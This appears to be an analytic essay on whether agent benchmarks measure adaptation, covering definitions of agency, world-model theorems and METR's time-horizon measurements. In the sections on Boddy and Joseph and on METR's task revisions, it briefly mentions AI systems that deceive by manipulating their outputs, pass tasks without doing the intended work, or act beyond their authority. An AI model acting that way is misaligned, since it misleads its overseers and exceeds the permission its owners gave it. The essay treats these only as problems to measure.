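# Benchmarks for long-running AI agents and whether they measure adaptation

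## The claim about agent benchmarks and how to test it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act repeatedly. The model receives a description of the situation, picks an action, receives the result and picks again. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Early benchmarks had short tasks in orderly environments. Agents now work for hours at a time, and in real use their environment can change while they work. People disagree about how well the benchmarks measure performance on that kind of work.

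Aampe, a software company, claims in an undated essay that current benchmarks either do not measure how agents perform as their environment grows more complex, or do measure it and "show that LLMs [large language models] consistently fall short." Aampe names no benchmark to support this.

Aampe starts by setting aside the old dispute over what agency is. It argues that a machine can act agentically without having agency, so it wants agentic behaviour defined by what the behaviour achieves, whatever happens inside the system. Aampe grants that a language model can meet this definition in a stable environment with clear feedback. It expects the model's imitation of agency to break down when signals come late, feedback is ambiguous, and goals conflict and shift. Aampe thinks language models lack "semantic-associative learning", which means forming general concepts from experience and tying them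 to outcomes.

Aampe has a commercial interest in that diagnosis. Its *AI Marketing Personalization Platform* page advertises a dedicated agent for each of a client's customers, and *LLMs aren't sufficient to build agentic systems* (Wheeler, 2025), written by one of Aampe's founders, describes language models as an appendage to the company's product. The marketing-software firm MoEngage announced in June 2026 that it had bought Aampe (Nicastro, 2026, *MoEngage Acquires Aampe to Put a Dedicated AI Agent Behind Every Customer*). But the diagnosis and the claim about benchmarks can be judged separately. If an agent built on a language model adapted well by some other route, a definition based on performance would have to count it as adaptive.

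In principle, a single benchmark could refute the claim as worded, if it made the environment more complex and such agents still performed well. In practice, the wording makes the claim harder to test. "Fall short" needs a standard, such as a skilled person or a simple program that never adapts, and an agent can beat the program but still lose to the person. "Consistently" needs a date, because a low score from an early 2026 model is weak evidence about its successors.

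### One month in a shop

An agent might run a small online lamp shop for thirty days. The *environment* is everything the agent observes and acts on: stock, suppliers, customers, and the bank account. The agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, which is the software around the model. The harness shows the model each morning's sales report, turns text such as "order 40 lamps" into a real order, and stores notes so that the model can read on day 20 what it wrote on day 3.

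A *run* is one attempt, from the agent's first action on day 1 to its last on day 30. *Feedback* is any information from the environment about how well the run is going, such as a sales figure or a complaint. The *score* is the number the benchmark computes from the run, such as the profit at the end of the month. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is a test with much the same structure, in which an agent runs a simulated startup for a year.

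Researchers disagree about whether the harness is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the agent as the model and its prompting alone, while *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) includes the harness. The wider definition suits Aampe's claim better. A model cannot run a shop on its own, because it keeps nothing from one step to the next unless the harness supplies it again.

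*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) goes further and locates adaptation and error recovery in the harness rather than the model. That seems too strong. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave five models the same text interface to the same game, and success rates on the smallest board ranged from 2% to 50%. A benchmark score therefore clearly depends on the model as well as the harness, and Yehudai and colleagues criticise most current benchmarks for conflating their contributions.

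### Longer tasks and changing ones

Agent tests have become much longer. In WebShop (2022), an agent shopped on a simulated website, and the first coding tests were short, self-contained exercises. In 2023 came WebArena, a set of fully working websites, and SWE-bench, which uses real problem reports from software projects. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) still found that most benchmarks used short episodes or single interactions. SWE-bench Pro followed in 2025 with 1,865 programming tasks, many of which take hours of effort. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, released by July 2026, agents work through a computer's text terminal. Its runs averaged 88.9 minutes and 9.8 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Grok 4.5, the best of seventeen models, passed 28.3% of the tasks, with a pass defined as a reward of at least 0.95.

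A long task doesn't necessarily require adaptation, though. *Adaptation* is a change in behaviour, caused by feedback, that maintains or improves performance. Copying 1,000 customer records from one database to another takes at least 1,000 actions, and an error at record 600 spoils the result, but an agent could write out the whole procedure before starting and never revise it. A single day in the lamp shop can require more adaptation, because if the supplier goes bankrupt at noon, the morning's plan no longer works and the agent needs a new one.

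Chen and colleagues address a related confusion by distinguishing the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists across steps or sessions. Each can vary independently. A model that can attend to a very long text may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

Some experimental evidence suggests that longer tasks don't necessarily require more adaptation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) examines methods that automatically rewrite an agent's harness. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, these methods often did worse than simply using more computation on each attempt. They brought clear gains on two long games, which were chosen because success depends heavily on adaptation. This contrast is only suggestive, because agents already scored fairly high on Terminal-Bench,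 which left less room for improvement.

### What makes an environment complex

*Environmental complexity* covers how much is hidden from the agent, how fast conditions change, how late and unclear feedback is, and how much goals conflict. Aampe's own list leaves out the first of these and adds changing goals.

Psychologists worked out a similar list for people long before language models existed. *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?* gives five features of complex problems that researchers in the field accept: many variables, links between them, hidden information, change over time and contradictory goals. In *Complex Problem Solving*, Dörner and Funke (2017) describe an early simulation called Lohhausen, which had more than 2,000 variables and in which participants acted as mayor of a small town for ten simulated years.

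Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game includes most of this on a small board. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the five-by-five window around it.

| Part of complexity | In the lamp shop | In the psychologists' list | In the grid game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | A supplier's finances | Variables that the solver cannot fully see | The small window; tiles with undisclosed effects |
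| Change | A price rise halfway through the month | A situation that moves with or without the solver | "Weather" that alters how well actions work; hazards that spread |
| Late or unclear feedback | An advert on day 3, higher sales on day 10, perhaps for another reason | Far-off effects and side effects | Misread tiles; moves that fail at random |
| Conflicting goals | Profit against satisfied customers | Several goals that contradict each other | Finishing against saving steps and avoiding penalties |

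The game matches the psychologists' list only loosely in places. Its feedback is noisy but mostly prompt, for instance, so it tests only half of the third row. The game also includes a disturbance that isn't on the list. Partway through a run, the agent's own actions can become less reliable or more costly, as might happen to a deployed agent after a software update.

The psychologists' list includes the number of variables, which the four parts leave out. A problem with a thousand records is big, but a fixed plan can still solve it, so size alone fits better with length.

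### Four questions for a benchmark

How far a benchmark bears on Aampe's claim depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Length: must performance last over many dependent steps?
2. Change: would a plan fixed at the start fail?
3. Learning: does the score separate an agent that uses feedback from one that does not?
4. Complexity: do the benchmark's authors make the environment harder in steps while they hold the rest fixed?

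Counting the actions an agent took is a poor way to measure a task's length, because a bad agent can take fifty actions failing at one small step. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead count the fewest actions an optimal policy would need (a policy is a rule for choosing the next action). By that measure, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 is eight actions long. The research organisation METR uses the time a skilled person would take. Neither number measures whether the steps depend on each other. For example, eight unrelated errands make a longer task than one errand, but a mistake in the third doesn't affect the fourth.

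*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise form of the change question. Let o₀ be the first observation and hₜ the whole history of observations, actions and rewards up to step t. An open-loop policy picks action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | o₀), so nothing that happens after the start can affect its choice. A closed-loop policy picks it with probability π(aₜ | hₜ). The answer to the change question is yes if every open-loop policy does badly. Open-loop policies can all do badly even in a world that doesn't change, because something was hidden at the start. For example, nobody can plan a software repair in detail before reading the code. Many interactive benchmarks pass in this weaker way.

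Changes that the agent doesn't cause are a harder requirement to meet, and a benchmark labeled "dynamic" may not include them. Yehudai and colleagues call an environment dynamic when the agent's own actions alter what it sees next, and seven of the eight benchmarks in their comparison qualify. *ComplexMCP* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that use software tools, compares it with seven earlier ones and credits only one of them with random variation in the environment. That comparison also promotes the new benchmark, and random variation alone doesn't give an agent a reason to change its plans. Changes can also come too late to test adaptation. In the grid game, the agent's abilities drift every 100 steps, but the four stronger models needed only 23 to 85 steps on average in the runs they won, so a typical win probably involved no drift.

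The lamp shop shows why learning needs a separate question. Suppose the shop sells 20 lamps a day at $10 each and buys them at $6, for a profit of $80 a day. On day 11, the supplier raises its price to $11. An agent that keeps buying from this supplier loses $20 a day and ends the 30-day month with a profit of $400. An agent that reads the invoice and immediately switches to a second supplier, at $7, ends with $2,000. Without the price rise, both agents would have made $2,400, and the score would not have measured their use of feedback.

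In the changed shop, an agent that happened to buy from the second supplier from day 1 and never read a report would end with $1,800. The score of a policy that is fixed at the start and ignores later feedback is a *non-adaptive baseline*. Here, choosing a different fixed policy raises that baseline from $400 to $1,800. Benchmark designers need to look for a strong baseline before they credit an agent's lead over it to learning.

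Measuring learning from one task to the next is a separate problem. SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, has 500 tasks. If an agent starts each one with no memory of the others, it can't apply what it learned in one task to another. Its average score therefore can't show learning across tasks, though it may reflect good use of feedback within them.

Wang and colleagues observe that most benchmarks report success rates without controlling task length. To vary complexity, they lengthen tasks step by step, either by inserting sub-tasks that an optimal policy cannot skip or by joining several tasks into one. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) similarly varies the difficulty of a block-stacking puzzle along four independent dimensions.

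The grid game shows how hard it is to get a clean result. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran 50 games on each of three board sizes, with every disturbance switched on. As the board grew from 6×6 to 8×8 to 10×10, GPT-5.2 won 48%, 40% and then 26% of its games, while Gemini 3 Pro won 50%, 28% and then 38%. With 50 games, the margin of error is roughly 13 points either way, so much of this movement could be chance. A bigger board also tends to mean a longer run with more changes of weather, so size, length and change all increase together. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also ran trials with only one disturbance switched on, the kind of test needed to answer the complexity question, but they used five games per setting, which is too few to distinguish a moderate effect from luck.

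## Definitions of agentic behaviour by what a system achieves

Aampe wants to define agentic behaviour by its results. Researchers have written several definitions of this kind, mostly for intelligence, and they disagree about which results count. Some of the definitions also depend on how a system works internally or on its history, which a tester can't see by watching a run.

### Passing for a person

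Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural criterion in 1950. A judge holds a typed conversation with a hidden partner, either a person or a computer. Under his criterion, a computer is intelligent if judges can't reliably tell it from a person. Turing chose this game because he saw that intelligence would be hard to define directly.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, review objections to the Turing test. One is that it rewards resemblance to people, so a computer would have to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. Another is that results depend on the judges, and at least one judge mistook a person for a machine because the person knew too much about Shakespeare. Resemblance to people is also the wrong target for an agent with a job to do. If an agent runs a lamp shop, the owner wants a profit and doesn't mind if the orders look nothing like a human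 shopkeeper's.

### Reward across every environment

Legg and Hutter replace resemblance with success. Informally, they say that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, treated purely as a closed-loop policy.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E contains every environment whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
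- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

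A system must do well at many different tasks to get a high score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards after which observations.

A high score also requires learning, though not in every environment. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, and feedback doesn't help. With biased coins, a good player keeps count of the results and adjusts the guess. The game tests adaptation only when the player doesn't know the coins' biases in advance.

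Υ is not computable because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require checking that no shorter program describes the same environment, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes Υ as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value as computation grows, but this doesn't readily provide a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments at random and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time.

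The weights are a bigger problem for Aampe's claim, which is about how agents do as complexity rises. The weights shrink so fast that an agent could fail in every environment above some high level of complexity and lose almost nothing from its total. K also differs from environmental complexity. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that has a high K but is easy, because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. To test Aampe's claim, you would want V for each environment separately, with the environments ordered by how much is hidden from the agent and how fast they change.

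*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights for another reason. It accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify giving simple environments more weight.

A benchmark's length can also change which agent ranks higher. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at step 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at step 1,000.

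### Learning speed, supervision and adaptation

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from both. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, builds on this definition.

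Suppose two agents both earn $2,000 in the lamp shop with the price rise, but one practised for two simulated months and the other for two hundred. If they started with equal knowledge, Chollet would rate the first higher. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent scores higher for learning fast during the test, regardless of how long it prepared. Chollet's approach seems right to me for measuring learning, but it is hard to apply to language models. A tester can count months of practice but can hardly measure what a model absorbed from its training text.

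Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used "agenticness" for the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. Bent (2025) reports in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that they break it into four components: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. This comes close to what Aampe is asking for. But a list of components doesn't specify how to weigh them, so a tester could rank an agent that handles a simple shop alone either above or below one that handles a chaotic shop with daily help from the owner.

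Bent adds temporal coherence as a separate dimension and sets minimum requirements for calling a system an agent. The system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep some representation of the environment's state between interactions. Bent's definition doesn't rest on performance alone, because the last requirement concerns the system's internals.

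The same is true of *functional agency*, which Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adapt from Kenton and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues had described agents as systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. Miehling and colleagues turn this into three conditions:

1. Action generation: the system can use information from the environment to produce actions that serve an objective.
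2. Outcome model: it can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
3. Adaptation: when that relation changes, it can change its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves performance.

Each condition can be met to different degrees. An ordinary thermostat has no functional agency, because its heating thresholds never change. A robotic gripper can update its policy when one of its parts becomes less responsive to commands. A language model adjusts to earlier parts of a conversation without changing its internal parameters, and a person can abandon a strategy altogether. Miehling and colleagues assign these grades by judgement. To measure adaptation, a tester would have to change the effects of actions partway through a run, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did when they made an agent's moves less reliable.

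| Definition | What a tester would record in the lamp shop | What else the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Whether judges mistake the agent's messages for a human shopkeeper's | Nothing |
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward in this shop and every other environment | How complex each environment is |
| Chollet | Practice needed to reach a given profit | The agent's prior knowledge and experience |
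| Shavit and colleagues | Difficulty of the goals and conditions, response to surprises, how often the owner steps in | How to weigh the components |
| Miehling and colleagues | Whether the agent changes supplier after the price rise and protects its profit | Whether it represents the effects of its orders |

### What success at long goals implies

A tester who observes only a system's behaviour can't check directly whether it has an outcome model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that succeeds at long enough goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, so the tester can infer the model from the agent's success.

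The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the shop's courier delivers a parcel on time with probability 0.7, and the tester wants to know whether that number can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. The tester gives the agent a goal with two ways to reach it: at most k of the next 100 parcels arrive on time, or more than k do. The agent must commit to one with its first action. A competent agent chooses "more than 50" when k = 50 and "at most 90" when k = 90. It switches somewhere near k = 70, which gives the tester an estimate of about 0.7 for the probability. The tester does this without looking inside the agent or asking it for a prediction. By repeating the test for every situation and action, the tester can reconstruct how the whole environment behaves.

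Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The failure rate δ means that the agent achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence for which this holds. If P is the true probability of some outcome, the error in the tester's estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. An agent with longer goals therefore needs a more accurate model, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent without any such model can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step.

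They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. The lamp shop violates most of these assumptions because bankruptcy is permanent, the supplier's finances are hidden, and the courier could become less reliable halfway through the month. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees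 only in part and to agents that act partly at random, as language models usually do. For these agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. It still assumes that the probabilities never change.

The theorem applies only to agents that meet its condition, and an average score on a fixed list of tasks doesn't establish that a current language model meets it. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent plans with it. A low score also doesn't show that an agent lacks such a model, because the agent may know its environment well but plan badly.

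Because the theorem assumes fixed probabilities, an agent that learned everything about a stable world in training could satisfy it without ever adapting to anything afterwards. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) that is more relevant to adaptation. It shows that an agent able to cope with a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables affect which. Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one. That's a good theoretical reason for benchmarks to measure task length and environmental change separately.

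The theorem also applies regardless of the agent's architecture or training, so Aampe can't use it to argue that the way language models learn prevents them from containing such a model.

### Lookup tables and bad luck

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine seems to have no intelligence, and the same method would pass any test of behaviour alone. Legg and Hutter accept this. If a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table.

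There is also a practical reply in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025), which points out that in a complex environment the table would need an entry for every possible variation. Even if the shop's daily report could take only ten forms, thirty days would allow 10³⁰ different histories, far too many to store.

A table with an entry for each history would also respond to feedback, which makes it a weaker counterexample to adaptation than it looks. For example, it would include a different order for the day after the supplier's invoice arrives. The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers any policy, so a good enough table would encode a model of the environment. Someone who finds that absurd might conclude that "contains a world model" is a more modest claim than it sounds.

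Small lookup tables are a more realistic worry. Legg and Hutter note that a computer could get a respectable IQ score using a handful of algorithms written for standard IQ questions, yet be nearly useless at anything else. A tester can guard against this by using environments the developers haven't seen.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that a system's behaviour can hide what it is capable of. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out its intentions. The researchers also worry that an observer may mistake mimicry for agency.

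The poker case is a reason not to judge a player by one game, but we can still judge by performance over thousands of hands, because the luck averages out. Legg and Hutter account for luck by using expected reward in their definition. They imagine a game in which saying "yes" wins $10 each round, until the thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. They don't count it as intelligence if a dim player happens to say "no" that time and survives.

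The case of a brain in an unresponsive body is harder to dismiss, and a capable model with a poor harness is a close parallel. More runs won't show what the model could do with a better harness. A tester can try several harnesses or state that the score applies to the model and harness together.

Kagan and colleagues classify systems by how they process information rather than by what they achieve. Class I systems have no memory and turn inputs directly into outputs. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rules. Kagan and colleagues argue that genuine agency requires Class III, though Class III doesn't guarantee it.

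Examining a system's internals doesn't always settle its class. Kagan and colleagues put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although engineers generally use both names for the same kind of controller. An agent built on a language model is even harder to classify. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during a run, which suggests Class II, but the harness stores notes that change how the model responds later, which suggests Class III. The agent's class depends on whether the notes count as part of its rules or as more input.

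### The choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. They start from an account in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make an arbitrary choice to decide whether a system meets each condition, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

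An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, and nothing in its behaviour rules that out. Whether a system seems adaptive also depends on how the observer describes it. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input looks fixed if you consider the whole rule, but adaptive if any change in output counts. Abel and colleagues take this point from Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

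Kagan and colleagues reply that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. I don't think the reply works against a performance definition. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can measure it once we've chosen one. A benchmark designer can state the choices in advance: the agent is the model plus its harness, the goal is the score, and adaptation is a response to feedback that maintains or raises that score. Two testers who accept those choices should get the same result.

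One drawback of this argument is that a tester who draws the boundary around the model alone might find no adaptation in the same run, and neither tester would be wrong. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, and they offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. One option they discuss, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to judge a description of a system as an agent by how useful it is. By that standard, a shop owner would include the harness in the boundary, because the owner pays for both the model and the harness.

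### Persistence without competence

All of these definitions treat agentic behaviour as a kind of success. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, think that this confuses agency with intelligence, and that agent benchmarks do the same when they score task completion. They define agency by three properties: *preference rigidity* (how consistently a system keeps its preferences and decision patterns across tasks), *independent operation* (how far it proceeds without human oversight), and *goal persistence* (how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles).

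On this view, an agent that runs the lamp shop for a month without consulting anyone could be highly agentic even if it consistently pursues profit and always loses money. An excellent agent that asks the owner to approve each order would be less agentic. Boddy and Joseph have a good reason to separate agency from competence: they want regulators to be able to limit agency, and an incompetent system that won't stop can do a lot of damage. They propose to measure agency from a model's internal activity, using simple classifiers trained to detect each property, partly because a deceptive system could manipulate its outputs. They acknowledge that this approach still needs empirical validation.

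The separation isn't as clean as they suggest. They describe goal persistence as adapting strategies when the first approach fails, which takes some competence. Preference rigidity, on the other hand, can hurt performance. One of their examples is favouring certain approaches whatever the task requires, which in the shop could mean staying with the old supplier after the price rise. An agent could therefore become more agentic by their measure and lose money as a result.

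To test Aampe's claim about whether agents "fall short", a tester needs a measure of competence. But independence still matters, because a score may not show how much help the agent had. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly argues against reducing agency to a single task score, and proposes measuring separately whether a system acts at the right time and stays within its authority. In the shop, a tester could report the $2,000 profit alongside how often the agent asked the owner what to do and how many orders it placed without permission.

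## Task length as a measure of ability

The best-known measure of an agent's competence at long tasks is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. People misunderstand this and other points often enough that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, complained of "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph", in an interview that Derek Thompson quotes.

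### From tasks to a curve

METR first collects tasks that a program can score. Its original suite, published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 were single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks from a collection called HCAST that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven were AI research problems that take at least eight hours.

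METR then needs to know how long the tasks take people. For HCAST, 140 engineers made 563 attempts, and METR used 286 successful ones to time its 97 tasks, or about three per task. A task's length is the average time of its successful attempts. If METR has no successful attempt at a task, it estimates the length.

Next, METR runs each model on the tasks and records how often it succeeds. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

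P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- P is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the model's 50% horizon.
- b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero, the exponential equals 1 and P is one half, so METR takes the horizon to be the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

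The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, set P = 0.8. The exponential must then equal 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, which means that

b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

Solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.386/b).

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is 38% of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much flatter curve on the original suite. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings, so the slope b is about 1.386/3.42 = 0.41. At that slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length.

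On this curve, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the model would still complete some tasks beyond its horizon and fail many just below it. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% success only on those that take a person about seven seconds or less. A model that made errors at a constant rate would produce a differently shaped curve.

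The choice of success rate can also change which model looks better. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but The Decoder notes that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a steeper slope of 0.64 would have the same 80% horizon as Opus 4.5, 27 minutes.

### The trend up to early 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It updated 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73 from HCAST, which brought the total to 228. Most of the removed tasks and some of the updated ones had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to pass without doing the intended work. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

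| Model | 50% horizon on the original suite (minutes) | 50% horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval on TH1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and recomputing the horizon for each sample. The intervals show how much the horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks. They don't account for the possibility that all the tasks differ from real work in the same way.

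The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, using old estimates for the earliest models, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Those rates correspond to growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times per year, so two-year forecasts from the same graph can differ widely.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The original suite gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new suite than on the original. A horizon therefore depends on the suite used to measure it, much as Legg and Hutter's score depends on how environments are weighted.

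METR also switched to different software for running the tests, and compared the two systems by running five models on the original tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences are well within the intervals, but a more sensitive task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and o3 did better with the old software. METR suspects that the old software, including its prompts, suited those two models slightly better.

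By February 2026, the suite was becoming too easy for the models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That estimate was twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained to determine the upper end of the curve. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

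METR doesn't measure every model, and it warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that some measurements arrive long after a release. Others have filled the gaps by extrapolation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's index of general capability, using the past relation between such scores and time horizons. His estimate assumes that the relation still holds for tasks longer than almost any that METR had timed.

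### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, with the clearest gains where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

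Models did worse on work that requires judgment. In one task, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs, and METR employees considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models show signs of progress on the first task. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If both descriptions cover the same designs, METR's bar must be lower than usefulness to its staff. Even so, the improvement weakens Aampe's claim that language models "consistently" fall short.

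Newsroom America attributes part of the gap between coding and judgment to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check each attempt. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Aampe expects language models to fail under certain conditions, including late and unclear feedback.

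But a bad design for an evaluation isn't necessarily a failure to adapt, because an agent that submits one design and learns nothing about its quality until the researchers have scored it has no feedback to respond to. To test adaptation, METR would have to give the agent the researchers' comments and check whether its second design was better. It could then compare the improvement with that of an agent that tried twice without seeing comments, since a second attempt might be better by luck.

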